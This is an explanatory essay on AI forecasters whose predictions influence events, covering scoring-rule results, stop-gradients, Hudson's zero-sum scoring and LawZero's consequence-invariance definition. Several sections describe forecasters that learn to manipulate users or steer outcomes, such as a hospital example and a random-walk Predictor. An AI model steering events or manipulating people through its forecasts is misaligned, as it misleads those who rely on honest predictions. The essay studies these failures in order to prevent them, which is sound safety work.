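There are infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules, so perhaps one of them makes honest reporting optimal even when the forecast changes the event. Oesterheld and colleagues looked for such a rule with AI forecasters in mind. They count a report as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes given that it has made that report, so an honest report is a fixed point.

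They proved that no strictly proper rule works for every response. For any such rule and any fixed point that leaves every outcome possible, there is a response that has only that fixed point but makes some other report score better. This can happen even when the response dampens the forecast's influence, as the fans' response does.

For a binary event, the shift term at a fixed point is zero only if a small change in the report leaves the event's probability unchanged, or if the forecaster gets the same score whether or not the event happens. Leaving aside reports that rule out some outcome, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point, under mild assumptions about how a smooth response is drawn at random.

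They also showed that, for squared error and a binary event, the gap between the best report and the true chance is at most s × |p − 1/2|, where s is the steepest slope of the response. In the concert example, this bound is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.2.

For binary events, a designer who knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence can make the error as small as desired. The error at the best report equals the slope of the response multiplied by h/h′, where h is the difference between the scores for the two outcomes and h′ is the rate at which h changes with the report. If h grows exponentially, h/h′ is constant and can be made very small. In the concert example, with an exponential rule whose growth rate is 50, the best report would be 0.62 and the true chance 0.61.

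That rule penalizes a small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily near 2/3 as near 1/2, so a model trained on it would have little incentive to be accurate near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such small errors has this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Even with these uneven penalties, the rule favors either the highest or the lowest fixed point when there are several.

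This repair is impossible when there are three or more possible outcomes. Under any rule, and for any given strength of influence, the event can respond to the forecast in ways that lead to an error above a certain size. When the influence is weak, that size is at least proportional to its strength. Many questions people would ask an AI system have more than two possible answers.

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with squared error and linear responses to see how large typical errors are. In the version with five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random responses and got results for 948. Treating each set of five probabilities as a point in space, the best report was on average 0.10 from the true probabilities (median 0.076) and 0.15 from the fixed point. Errors tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence, but the correlation was only 0.31. The simulated forecaster knows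 exactly how the world will respond and optimizes perfectly, so these errors reflect the incentive and were not measured in any trained model.

### Learners that ignore their own influence

The scoring-rule results assume a forecaster that optimizes its report and the report's effect together. In a companion post, Treutlein and Hudson, who also co-wrote the scoring-rule paper, consider a forecaster that knows about the effect but does not optimize it. They place a stop-gradient in front of the forecaster's model of the world. A stop-gradient is an instruction that prevents a training signal from passing through part of a computation. The forecaster still computes f(p) but treats it as fixed when adjusting p.

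This removes the shift term. For the concert, the remaining slope is (0.3 − 0.5p)/(p(1 − p)), which is zero only at p = 0.6. Treutlein and Hudson also describe this as a game between two parts of the forecaster. One part picks the report p that scores best against the current belief q, and the other sets q to match f(p). Under a strictly proper score, both parts are making their best choice only when p = q = f(p), so the equilibria of the game are exactly the fixed points of f.

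A learner of this kind can settle only at a fixed point, but it may never settle. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small gradient steps converge from a nearby start if the slope of the response at the fixed point is below 1. On the road where the chance is 1 − p, small steps converge to 0.5, but full retraining alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

Ordinary training on observed outcomes often has this effect without an explicit stop-gradient, because the outcomes enter the calculation as plain data. Policy gradients bring the shift term back, and so does estimating the average score of each possible report and picking the highest. A search over training settings can have the same result, as with the company that kept its most profitable forecaster. If one newspaper printed 0.6 and another printed 0.82, a search for the lowest total loss would keep the second, because its log loss is 0.638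 and the first's is 0.673.

As in the previous section's toy case, the answer depends on how the world responds to the forecast. If the fans were less excitable and the chance were 0.3 + 0.2p, the fixed point would be 0.375 instead of 0.6. Treutlein and Hudson add that a trained model may pursue a different objective on new questions, and that an honest fixed point can be harmful. In the bank example, an honest forecast of 0.9 means that a bank run is likely. A designer would then have to choose among fixed points at deployment or score only forecasts that nobody has read. A later section discusses both options.

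### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's 2025 paper presents a way to score forecasters so that they can influence events but gain nothing by doing so. In the setting it studies, a decision maker asks for a forecast for each possible action and then chooses an action. Only the forecast for the chosen action is scored, because nobody finds out what the other actions would have led to.

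In the intensive care unit, an honest forecaster would give a 90% risk of death without extra care and 20% with it. The hospital would provide the care, and the forecaster's expected log loss would be 0.50. If the forecaster instead gave a 95% risk with extra care, the care would look harmful, so the hospital would withhold it and score the forecaster on its accurate 90% forecast, for an expected loss of 0.33. The false forecast lowers the expected loss because death at 90% is easier to predict than death at 20%. Hudson builds on a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule for a single forecaster solves this problem if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

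Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. The rewards add up to zero. An action with predictable results raises every forecaster's score equally, so none gains by bringing it about. For each action, the decision maker considers only the most favorable forecast. If one forecaster falsely says 95% with extra care and the other truthfully says 20%, the hospital provides the care. The liar's expected log loss is then 2.41, which is 1.91 worse than the other's 0.50. Lying together also fails, because each forecaster would gain 1.91 by switching to the truth.

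The main theorem generalizes this. When all forecasters know the true probabilities, in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew them too, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may still be inaccurate. Another theorem shows that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this zero-sum form can achieve this result. Hudson infers that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

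Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A random neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences tended to choose the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the gradient pass through the forecast's effect on the user's choice during training, so the shift term was present. Models trained this way without zero-sum scoring became the most accurate about the action the user chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the user's results leveled off early. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy kept improving and the user ended up better off.

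In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Zero-sum scoring between two slightly different versions of the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than blocking the gradient through the user's choice. Scoring a model against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as blocking the gradient.

Hudson's theorem covers influence that passes through a choice among listed actions, and some influence remains if the list is vague. For example, if a diner asks only about restaurants and not about dishes, a forecast can still affect what the diner orders. The same cancellation also works in the concert example, even though thousands of fans respond and nobody chooses from a list. Suppose the newspaper prints the average of two forecasts and pays each forecaster its log score minus the other's. If both say 0.6 and one moves to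 0.7, the chance rises to 0.625 and that forecaster loses about 0.012 on average. A lone forecaster paid its plain log score would gain 0.020 from the same move.

The assumption that all forecasters know the same true probabilities is strong. The method still worked when Hudson's two models disagreed a little, but they were slightly different versions of one small network in an artificial world.

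### A proper score can be a reward

In reinforcement learning terms, the printed forecast in the concert example is the action, the fans are the environment, and the log score is the reward. The two-button comparison gives the same result here. If the fans stopped reading the newspaper, the best report would drop from 0.82 to 0.3, even though the old record and the prior would not change.

A strictly proper score therefore acts as a reward when the forecast can influence the outcomes that determine the score. A forecaster that fully maximizes the score has an incentive to make events predictable, including events nobody wants. Training on log loss does not rule this out. Whether a system acquires this incentive depends on whether its training includes the shift term or a selection step with the same effect.

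## How has independence from consequences been defined formally?

To train an honest forecaster, designers must prevent the effects of its forecasts from influencing training, so they need a definition of what counts as such influence. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to forecast the result accurately. The player can do so by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game.

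In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI Predictor, Bengio and colleagues first state in words that the training objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions may not reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the "realized, predicted, or desired" consequences of deploying its answers. "Realized" rules out the company that kept its most profitable forecaster, and "predicted" rules out the planner that works from an old log. "Desired" covers good consequences too, so training may not favor a Predictor for preventing harm. The Scaffold, the software around the Predictor, must prevent harm instead, using explicit criteria.

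The rule depends on the word "because", which is hard to check. An objective is a formula that turns a Predictor's answers into a number, and it doesn't contain the designer's reasons. A penalty on high forecasts for one team might correct a known bias in the data, or it might help the other team win. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a formal condition, consequence-invariance. Roughly, an objective meets it if swapping equally likely futures doesn't change the number.

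### Earlier versions of the idea

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues relied on isolating training from the outside world. They acknowledged that an agent could still learn in a simulation, but replied that Scientist AI has no explicit reward signal. They added that it maintains many hypotheses, keeps no memory between queries and answers questions of every kind. These last three features make it less like a typical agent, but they don't limit what its objective can favor.

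The 2025 paper also required every question to have only one correct answer, because a hidden process could otherwise select among the correct answers based on their effects. A question has more than one correct answer if its premise has probability zero, since the ratio that defines the conditional probability is then 0/0 and any answer fits. Self-fulfilling forecasts can also have several correct answers, such as the 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 that could each come true for the same bank. One remedy was to ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. For the concert, the only correct answer to that question is 0.3, but this forecast is wrong once the newspaper prints it.

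In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues came closer to a definition. They described the preference that makes an agent goal-directed as breaking a prior symmetry. They wanted the predictor, and every update to it, to be invariant to any choice of utility function over the effects of its predictions, but they gave no mathematical test. They also changed the training question to the probability of an event if the predictor were to output q, for various values of q. They called evaluating such questions accurately an open problem. The paper that followed in the summer kept these questions and made the symmetry exact.

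### Past, future and deployed answers

The formal model has a true-or-false variable for each of a vast number of statements, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A causal model gives each variable an equation that determines its value from its causes and random noise. A possible world assigns a value to every variable and specifies which causal models are correct.

Bengio and colleagues divide the variables into past and future by their relation to the dataset. The past contains the dataset, anything that could have caused part of it, and the causal models themselves. The future contains everything else. In the weather example, the past includes the ten recorded days and the town's rain rate, which helped produce the record. The future includes tomorrow's weather and the Predictor's deployed answers, written Q̃ to distinguish them from Q, the trained Predictor. Bengio and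 colleagues allow only causal models in which the deployed answers have no influence on the dataset used to train the Predictor.

The Predictor has to treat a deployed answer as an intervention. Someone who finds an old newspaper that gave a concert a 90% chance of selling out may infer that the band was already popular, since popularity would explain the forecast. If an experimenter had set the printed figure, as in do(0.9), it would not be evidence about the band, and its only possible effect would be to bring in more fans. Adding a do(.) clause to a question should therefore change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but not the past. When training simulates the consequences of an answer, no training signal may pass back through that answer into the Predictor.

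For instance, the chance that the concert sells out given do(0.3) has the single value 0.45, so the posterior doesn't have to pick a self-fulfilling forecast. The Scaffold looks for such a forecast, called a fixed point, which for the concert is 0.6. If there are several fixed points, the Scaffold must choose among them by explicit, audited criteria, in code that people can read. If there is none, it can release a forecast that differs slightly from the resulting probability.

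### Relabelling the future

Suppose two evenly matched teams, Red and Blue, will play after the Predictor's deployment. Swapping the winner in every possible world leaves the past unchanged. It also leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the two results were equally likely.

Bengio and colleagues define a consequence shuffling as a one-to-one mapping σ from possible worlds to possible worlds that leaves every past variable unchanged and preserves the prior P₀. Preserving the prior means that P₀(σE) = P₀(E) for every event E, where σE is the event that σ maps E to.

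The relabelling σ must leave the past unchanged, including whatever helped to cause it. Suppose a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Before the first toss, heads and tails are equally likely. After nine heads in a row, a sensible learner expects more heads. Swapping heads and tails everywhere would preserve the prior, but it would also turn the nine recorded heads into tails. If this swap were allowed, the learner would wrongly be judged prejudiced. The coin's bias helped to cause the record, so σ must leave the bias fixed too. With the bias fixed toward heads, the next toss has a 0.8 chance of heads and a 0.2 chance of tails. Swapping only those two results would change the prior, so no permitted relabelling swaps them.

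Many relabellings remain, because the model represents all randomness by fair, independent noise, and σ may rearrange any noise that acts after deployment. For example, an event with a 1/4 chance can be represented as two fair coins both landing heads. A relabelling can map "heads, heads" to "heads, tails", which is equally likely, though the new event may have no natural description.

Relabellings can also swap self-fulfilling forecasts that have the same prior probability. In the bank example, a relabelling could swap a published 0.1 followed by calm with a published 0.9 followed by a run, since each forecast is followed by that result nine times in ten. But in a realistic model, a swap has to preserve the logical relations between all events. If it exchanges Red and Blue, it must also exchange the celebrations, the headlines and the betting losses.

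### Invariant predictors, objectives and training

Write Q(y | x) for the probability that the Predictor gives to y when x holds. The relabelled Predictor, σQ, answers each question the way Q answers the relabelled question:

(σQ)(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

If Q gives Red a 0.7 chance of winning, σQ gives Red 0.3.

A Predictor is consequence-invariant if σQ = Q for every permitted σ, on all questions whose relabelled versions it can also answer. In the match example, such a Predictor forecasts 0.5 for Red. An objective J is invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q), so forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 for Red get the same score. A training process is invariant if an update from σQ to σQ′ is exactly as likely as an update from Q to Q′. For example, a training step must be as likely to move a forecast of 0.7 to 0.6 as to move a forecast of 0.3 to 0.4.

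Bengio and colleagues require the objective and the training process to be invariant, but not the Predictor during training. This is weaker than the March statement, which covered the predictor itself. A randomly initialized network will favor one team by accident, and a partly trained one probably will too. An accidental lean toward Red may survive for a while, but training can't strengthen it in order to help Red win. The condition also helps support a bound on the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor, which a later section examines.

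### Why the posterior is invariant

The proof takes a few lines. Let D be the dataset. By the definition of conditional probability, the posterior's answer to a relabelled question is

P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D)

The dataset is in the past, so σ leaves it unchanged and D can be replaced by σD. The numerator is then the prior probability of the relabelled version of "y and x and D", which equals P₀(y and x and D) because relabelling preserves prior probabilities. In the same way, the denominator equals P₀(x and D). Their ratio is P₀(y | x and D), the posterior probability for the original question.

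The proof doesn't assume a good prior or a large amount of data. A posterior computed from a poor prior and three data points is also invariant, relative to that prior.

### Why an objective with a preferred future is not

Suppose the crowd supports whichever team the forecast favors, so that publishing p as Red's chance of winning makes the true chance 0.1 + 0.8p. Suppose also that the prior is symmetric between the two teams, both for the published forecast and for the winner. The posterior for a Red victory is then 0.5.

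A Predictor that gives Red 0.6 and one that gives Red 0.4 are equally far from the posterior of 0.5, with a squared distance of 0.01. Their scores differ if the objective also includes a penalty of 0.1 times the chance that Blue wins after publication. Publishing the forecast of 0.6 leaves Blue with a 0.42 chance, for a total of 0.052, while publishing the forecast of 0.4 leaves Blue with a 0.58 chance, for a total of 0.068. An invariant objective would have scored the two Predictors equally, because each is the relabelled version of the other.

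Bengio and colleagues give a general version of this argument. Suppose two equally accurate Predictors give answers that promote different events, E₁ and E₂, with the same prior probability, and an objective prefers the Predictor that promotes E₁ for that reason alone. If the two events are swapped, its preference between the relabelled Predictors should reverse. But an invariant objective gives every Predictor the same score before and after relabelling, so its preference can't reverse. They call this an argument rather than a theorem because "for that reason alone" has no formal definition.

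The incentive to make events predictable, described in the previous section, is harder to detect this way. In the Red and Blue match, publishing 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.25, while publishing either 0 or 1 gives 0.10. An objective that counts the effect of publication therefore strongly rewards steering the outcome. But it gives p and 1 − p the same score, so swapping the teams doesn't reveal the incentive.

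Other relabellings may expose the objective, for example one that rearranges the noise behind the result without changing the published forecast, but only if the Predictor also answers questions about the odd events that such a relabelling produces. The rule in words excludes the objective immediately, because the objective selects forecasts for their effects. A designer who relied only on the obvious symmetries could miss it.

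### Steering a random walk

In the paper's example, a marker on the whole numbers moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor publishes a probability that the next step will be to the right. Publishing a probability makes it true only if it is from 1/4 to 3/4, because the chance of a step to the right always stays within that range.

Accuracy therefore can't determine which forecast to publish. A Predictor could draw the marker toward +3 by publishing 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of +3 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right, and all of these forecasts would be correct.

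Suppose that the marker is at 0 at deployment and that the prior treats all possible forecasts as equally likely. Every possible world then has a mirror image. Steps to the right become steps to the left, and a forecast of q at position z becomes a forecast of 1 − q at position −z. This swap changes neither the past nor the prior, so an invariant Predictor must satisfy

Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

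Let the push to the right at position z be b(z) = Q(right | z) − 1/2. The equation then becomes b(−z) = −b(z), so b(0) = 0. Steering toward +3 requires a push of +1/4 at −1, 0 and +1. An invariant Predictor that pushes right at +1 must push left equally hard at −1 and can't push at 0. It can at most draw the marker toward +3 from the right of zero and toward −3 from the left.

Steering the marker toward zero, however, satisfies the equation. This means pushing it left when it is on the right, and right when it is on the left. At full strength, this keeps the marker within one step of zero about 78% of the time in the long run. Without any push, the marker would on average be about eight steps from zero after 100 steps. A Predictor could therefore control the marker tightly even if all its forecasts come true and it satisfies the mirror symmetry.

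Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry does not protect against steering toward a target it leaves unchanged. Here the starting point is such a target, so the symmetry does not exclude a Predictor that keeps the marker where it was at deployment.

More symmetries give more protection. In a second version, the marker moves around a ring, and a random shift after deployment makes every starting position equally likely. Bengio and colleagues argue that an invariant Predictor can't distinguish the positions and so can't steer toward any particular one. In general, the amount of protection depends on how many relabellings map an event to a distinct counterpart that the Predictor's query language can express. They call this a critical caveat but do not analyze it.

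### Limits of the condition

The condition depends on the prior. Suppose the prior is certain that the deployed forecasts will be the ones that steer the marker toward +3. The mirror-image forecasts then have prior probability zero, so the mirror swap is no longer a permitted relabelling. The posterior consists of the steering forecasts, and the proof shows that it is invariant. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar case in a footnote and conclude that any definition satisfied by the posterior must be sensitive to the prior. They intend to use a broad prior that favors short descriptions. Their argument does not cover a prior or dataset engineered to steer events.

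The condition also does not constrain the Predictor when no symmetry moves the relevant events. If 30% of concerts sell out, no permitted relabelling swaps selling out with not selling out. Most outcomes that people care about are probably like this, since a war or a bank run is rarely exactly as likely as its absence. Such an event may still have equally likely counterparts at the level of noise, but these constrain the Predictor only if it can answer questions about them. An outcome that the past already determines has no counterparts. The definition still covers the Predictor's influence on events through its own answers, because deployed answers are future variables.

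Invariance also differs from accuracy. A Predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is invariant but useless, while one that matches the posterior everywhere except for giving Red 0.501 is not invariant.

An auditor also can't easily certify invariance from a Predictor's behavior. To prove a violation, the auditor must find a permitted relabelling that moves the relevant events, which requires knowing the prior over whole worlds. Proving compliance means covering every relabelling. Bengio and colleagues describe the condition as a specification, not a practical test, and say they may eventually want to relax it. They think designers could still build an objective that is invariant by construction.

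### Building invariance into the objective

One way is to average the distance between the Predictor's answer and the posterior's answer over many questions, giving each question the same weight as its relabelled versions, so that training would ask about a Red victory as often as about a Blue one. Relabelling the Predictor then only changes the order of the terms in the average, because the posterior answers both versions of a question alike.

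Bengio and colleagues write that even weighting of this kind automatically makes training satisfy the formal requirement. This argument is convincing for the objective but less so for the update rule, because gradient descent changes a network's answers indirectly, by changing its parameters. If the dataset contains far more about Red than about Blue, a network may learn faster from questions about Red. Two networks with mirrored answers might therefore not respond to the same training step in mirrored ways.

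A real training run also can't look up the posterior. The paper therefore suggests an objective in two parts:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Q_past stands for the Predictor's answers about the dataset, its causes and the mechanisms that explain it. Q_future stands for its answers about the future, including the effects of deployment. The first part of the objective fits explanations to the data, and the second makes predictions follow from those explanations. The stop-gradient, sg, lets the second part use the explanations without changing them.

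Suppose the network has correctly learned from the record that the town has a 0.63 probability of being dry, with a rain rate of 0.2, and is otherwise wet, with a rate of 0.5. These beliefs imply a 0.31 chance of rain on a future day, but the network forecasts 0.40. Training could remove the mismatch by lowering the forecast to 0.31 or by lowering the probability of "dry" to 1/3. The stop-gradient allows only the change to the forecast. Without it, losses on predictions about the future, including the effects of the Predictor's own answers, could alter what the Predictor believes about the world.

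This construction works only if the mechanisms of the past also govern the future, which the paper makes a requirement. This assumption is safe for rain in a stable climate, but a dataset collected before any deployment may contain little about how people react to such a Predictor. Bengio and colleagues propose creating toy situations in which predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

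They consider the two-part objective sufficient to satisfy the rule as stated in words, but they have not analyzed whether it satisfies the formal condition. Their argument about preferred futures covers one standard way of breaking the rule. More generally, they have not shown that the formal condition excludes every violation, or that a training process that obeys the rule will be invariant.

### Criticism so far

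Later restatements haven't settled these questions. *AI Safety*, from September 2026, describes the condition only informally. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a critique of the symmetry definition itself.

An older objection to the 2025 proposal still applies to one part of the design. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that nobody can deduce the correct causal model without taking actions or making causal assumptions. If that is right, a Predictor trained on a fixed record may be unable to predict what would follow from do(0.9), and so could be wrong about the effects of its own answers even if its training met the formal condition perfectly.

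A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The 2026 paper restricts its causal models to ones that follow the order of time, and its toy situations would supply some of the missing experiments. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor will be unable to tell some causal models apart. In their example, which is harmless, one model has an object's mass in kilograms determine its mass in pounds, and the other has the reverse. Confusing a published forecast that causes a bank run with one that merely anticipates it would matter, because the Scaffold uses that answer to determine what to release.

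## Can reward maximization be rewritten as matching a posterior?

LawZero's safety case relies on a difference between training a system to match a posterior and training it to maximize reward. But researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning routinely rewrite reward maximization as computing a posterior, a technique called control as inference. They define an event called success, which is more probable when reward is higher, and infer what an agent probably did, given that it succeeded.

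The idea is fairly old. According to *What is value*, the first attempts, by Cooper and Shachter, replaced reward with an extra random variable, so that maximizing reward became the same as maximizing the probability of desired observations.

### From reward to a posterior

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives a derivation that many later papers cite. It begins with an agent that picks its actions at random. For simplicity, suppose that the agent sees its situation directly, so that p_env gives the probability of the next situation. The probability p(z) of a trajectory z, a full sequence of situations and actions, is then the familiar product of action and environment factors, but with a prior probability p(a), usually the same for all actions, in place of the policy.

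The next step adds a yes-or-no variable for success at each moment. Levine calls it an optimality variable and ties it to reward by definition:

P(success at step t | s_t, a_t) = exp( R(s_t, a_t) )

A probability can't exceed 1, so this formula works only if every reward is zero or less. Levine subtracts the largest possible reward from all of them, which doesn't change the posterior. An action with the largest reward then succeeds with probability 1, and an action whose reward is lower by 1 succeeds with probability 0.37. Many researchers skip the subtraction, and *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) calls the resulting "probabilities" above 1 harmless for the inference.

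Now condition on success at every step. The success probabilities multiply, and a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so a trajectory with total reward R(z) succeeds throughout with probability exp(R(z)). Bayes' rule gives

P(z | success) = p(z) × exp(R(z)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A trajectory is probable under this posterior if it could easily have happened by chance and if it earns a lot.

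The last step is to look for a policy π whose distribution over trajectories, q(z), is close to the posterior. This distribution is the same product as p(z), with π(a_t | s_t) in place of p(a_t). The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q(z) − log P(z | success) over trajectories drawn from q. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Apart from a constant, it is the same score that the variational learner used for the dry and wet towns.

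The p_env factors appear in both distributions and cancel. If all actions have equal prior probability, what remains is

divergence = constant − E[ R(z) ] − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are. It is the expected sum of −log π(a_t | s_t) over the steps. For a single choice between two actions, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 0.69 if it picks each with probability 1/2.

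The policy closest to the posterior is the one that maximizes expected reward plus entropy, which is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Hartikainen and colleagues, 2018) shows that if some actions have higher prior probability than others, the entropy bonus becomes a penalty for departing from the prior.

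### When every action has a certain result

In a deterministic environment, each action leads to one next situation. Every possible trajectory then has the same prior probability, and each additional unit of reward makes a trajectory e (about 2.7) times as probable under the posterior. A policy can match this posterior exactly, with a divergence of zero.

Suppose one button always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0.5. Conditional on success, the posterior probability of the worse button is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^1), or 0.38. A policy that presses it 38% of the time has an expected reward of 0.81 and an entropy of 0.66, for a total of 1.47. Always pressing the better button gives a total of 1, and pressing each button half the time gives 1.44. Conditioning on success and maximizing reward plus entropy therefore lead to the same policy.

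*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) uses this kind of inference to plan. In one example, a tower of four blocks stands at one of four locations on a ring, and the task is to move it to the opposite location, one block at a time. The program treats the first and last arrangements as observed data, although the last hasn't happened yet, and computes which moves probably came in between. The resulting plan spreads the blocks over all four locations and then rebuilds the tower at the goal. The first block is equally likely to go left or right, because both directions work equally well.

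### A gamble

The two calculations come apart when luck matters. Suppose one action pays 1 for certain. The other pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.5 on average. Both actions have prior probability one half. After subtracting 5 from every reward, Bayes' rule gives:

| What happens | Prior probability | Probability of success | Posterior given success |
|---|---|---|---|
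| The agent takes the sure 1 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.15 |
| The agent gambles and wins | 0.05 | 1 | 0.80 |
| The agent gambles and loses | 0.45 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

Given success, the probability that the agent gambled is 0.85. A plain reward maximizer would never gamble. An agent that used this posterior as its policy would gamble 85% of the time and earn 0.57 on average, less than the 0.75 it would earn by tossing a coin to decide.

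The arithmetic is correct. Most successes come from winning gambles, so success is evidence that the agent gambled, but it is also evidence that the agent was lucky. Wins make up only 10% of all gambles but 94% of successful ones. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, describes the same problem in the imitation of successful runs. Selecting those runs favors both good actions and "lucky draws" from the environment, and a learner that copies the actions can't re-create the luck. The problem disappears when the outcome of an action doesn't depend on chance.

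The posterior effectively replaces p_env with more favorable odds, and in a longer task it does so at every step. It ranks actions by the logarithm of the average of exp(reward), whereas a reward maximizer uses the average reward. For the gamble this gives log(0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9), or 2.76, compared with 1 for the sure payment. A rare, excellent outcome can therefore outweigh many poor ones. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) calls control as inference inherently "risk seeking" for this reason, while Rawat calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference.

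Some papers call the posterior's action probabilities the "optimal policy", which can mislead. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) stresses that these probabilities are called optimal only because they are conditional on the optimality variable, not because they minimize a cost.

### Agents that can change the odds

Levine explains the 2.76 by imagining an agent that can change the odds but incurs a penalty equal to the divergence between the new odds and the real ones. Raising the chance of winning from 10% to 94% would increase the gamble's average payout to 4.71 and incur a penalty of 1.96, which leaves 2.76. That would be a sensible choice for such an agent, but a gambler at a real machine can't change the odds.

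Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, studied agents that do have this control over chance. In one example, a fair coin is tossed, and heads costs 1 while tails costs nothing. The agent can bias the coin, but doing so adds a cost. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38. Leaving the coin fair would cost 0.5 on average, and forcing tails every time would cost 0.69. Bayes' rule gives the same 0.27 as the probability of heads given success, if tails always counts as success and heads does so with probability 1/e. In this class of problems, inference and control agree exactly even when outcomes are random, because the agent can actually produce the improved odds. The block-stacking problem belongs to the same class.

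Most control problems cannot be rewritten exactly as estimation problems. Todorov's *General duality between optimal control and estimation* showed that control is the larger class and that only some control problems have an exact counterpart in estimation. This limit applies only to exact inference, so reward maximization can still be presented as inference by using an approximation.

### Holding the odds fixed

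The variational version of control as inference keeps p_env at its true value and adjusts only the policy. The matching step in the derivation already did this, since q contained the real p_env. For the gamble, it means finding the probability b of gambling that maximizes

1 − 0.5b + H(b)

The first two terms are the expected reward, and H(b) is the entropy. The best b is 0.38, the same as for the button that always paid 0.5, because only the average payout now matters. This policy still diverges from the posterior by 1.44. Gambling 85% of the time would increase the divergence to 1.92, because most of the trajectories would then be losing gambles, which are rare under the posterior.

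*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, a 2010 paper by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, is another forerunner. It builds probability models for settings where information arrives step by step, so a choice can depend on what the agent has already seen but not on what comes later. A gambler, for example, bets before seeing the result.

The learned policy also depends on the direction of the divergence. The variational version averages over the policy's own trajectories. A learner could instead train with log loss on the actions from recorded successful runs, which averages over the posterior's trajectories, and it would then gamble 85% of the time.

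Russo proves, however, that exactly copying successful behavior never lowers the average reward if the probability of success is proportional to reward instead of exponential in it. In the example, the sure payment then succeeds with probability 0.2 and the gamble with probability 0.1. Given success, the probability that the agent gambled is 1/3, and copying this behavior raises the average reward from 0.75 to 0.83.

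A cutoff can do the opposite. If only rewards above 2 count as success, every successful run is a gamble, and the average reward falls to 0.5. Some planning algorithms use cutoffs. Millidge and colleagues note that the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples plans and keeps the best, in effect defines success as a total reward above a threshold.

### Lowering the temperature

The exponential formula usually includes a temperature α, so that the probability of success is proportional to exp(R/α). The variational objective becomes expected reward plus α times entropy. At high temperatures reward hardly matters and the choice is almost random, but as the temperature falls, reward counts for more. The gamble's share of the choices changes as follows:

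| Temperature | Plain posterior given success | Entropy-regularized policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 56% | 44% |
| 1 | 85% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 27% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.99% | 0.7% |

As α approaches zero, the plain posterior puts all its probability on the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. The entropy-regularized policy from the variational version instead approaches the action with the best average outcome, so it can get arbitrarily close to ordinary reward maximization.

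Rawat points out that at any temperature above zero, the policy falls short of the best expected reward. At temperature 1, its expected reward from these two actions is 0.81 instead of 1. It also gives some probability to every action, including catastrophic ones. But with an entropy bonus, the policy still favors actions for their results.

### Current uses

Researchers still use this framework to design learning and planning algorithms. In *FLAG*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive the reward-plus-entropy objective by minimizing a divergence between the policy and the posterior given success. They then train policies that can represent several good ways of doing a task, and test them on difficult control benchmarks. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) derives the same objective from the same success variable. *Sampling-Based Control via Entropy-Regularized Optimal Transport* (2026) uses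 a posterior over whole sequences of control inputs, in which better-scoring sequences are more probable. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) describes the variational form of control as inference, in which only the policy is free to vary.

Other recent work changes how reward enters the posterior. *Follow the Winners* (2026) replaces the exponential weights with weights based on each trajectory's rank among a set of samples. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) drops the success variable and puts a posterior on whole policies, each weighted by the exponential of its expected reward. This avoids the luck problem because the averaging over luck happens before the exponential is applied. If the only candidates are "always gamble" and "always take the sure payment", with equal prior weight, "always gamble" has a posterior probability of 0.38.

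### The environment inside the posterior

Suppose the owner of the machine raises the chance of the prize from 0.1 to 0.3. The entropy-regularized policy now gambles 62% of the time instead of 38%, and the plain posterior probability of gambling rises from 85% to 94%. Both rise only because the environment responds differently to the gamble, since the action prior, the rewards and the success being conditioned on are unchanged.

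The posterior changes because its generative model includes both p_env and the reward function. Bayes' rule alone does not make a posterior independent of consequences. The posterior for rain was independent of them only because its model and data left out what people did with the forecast.

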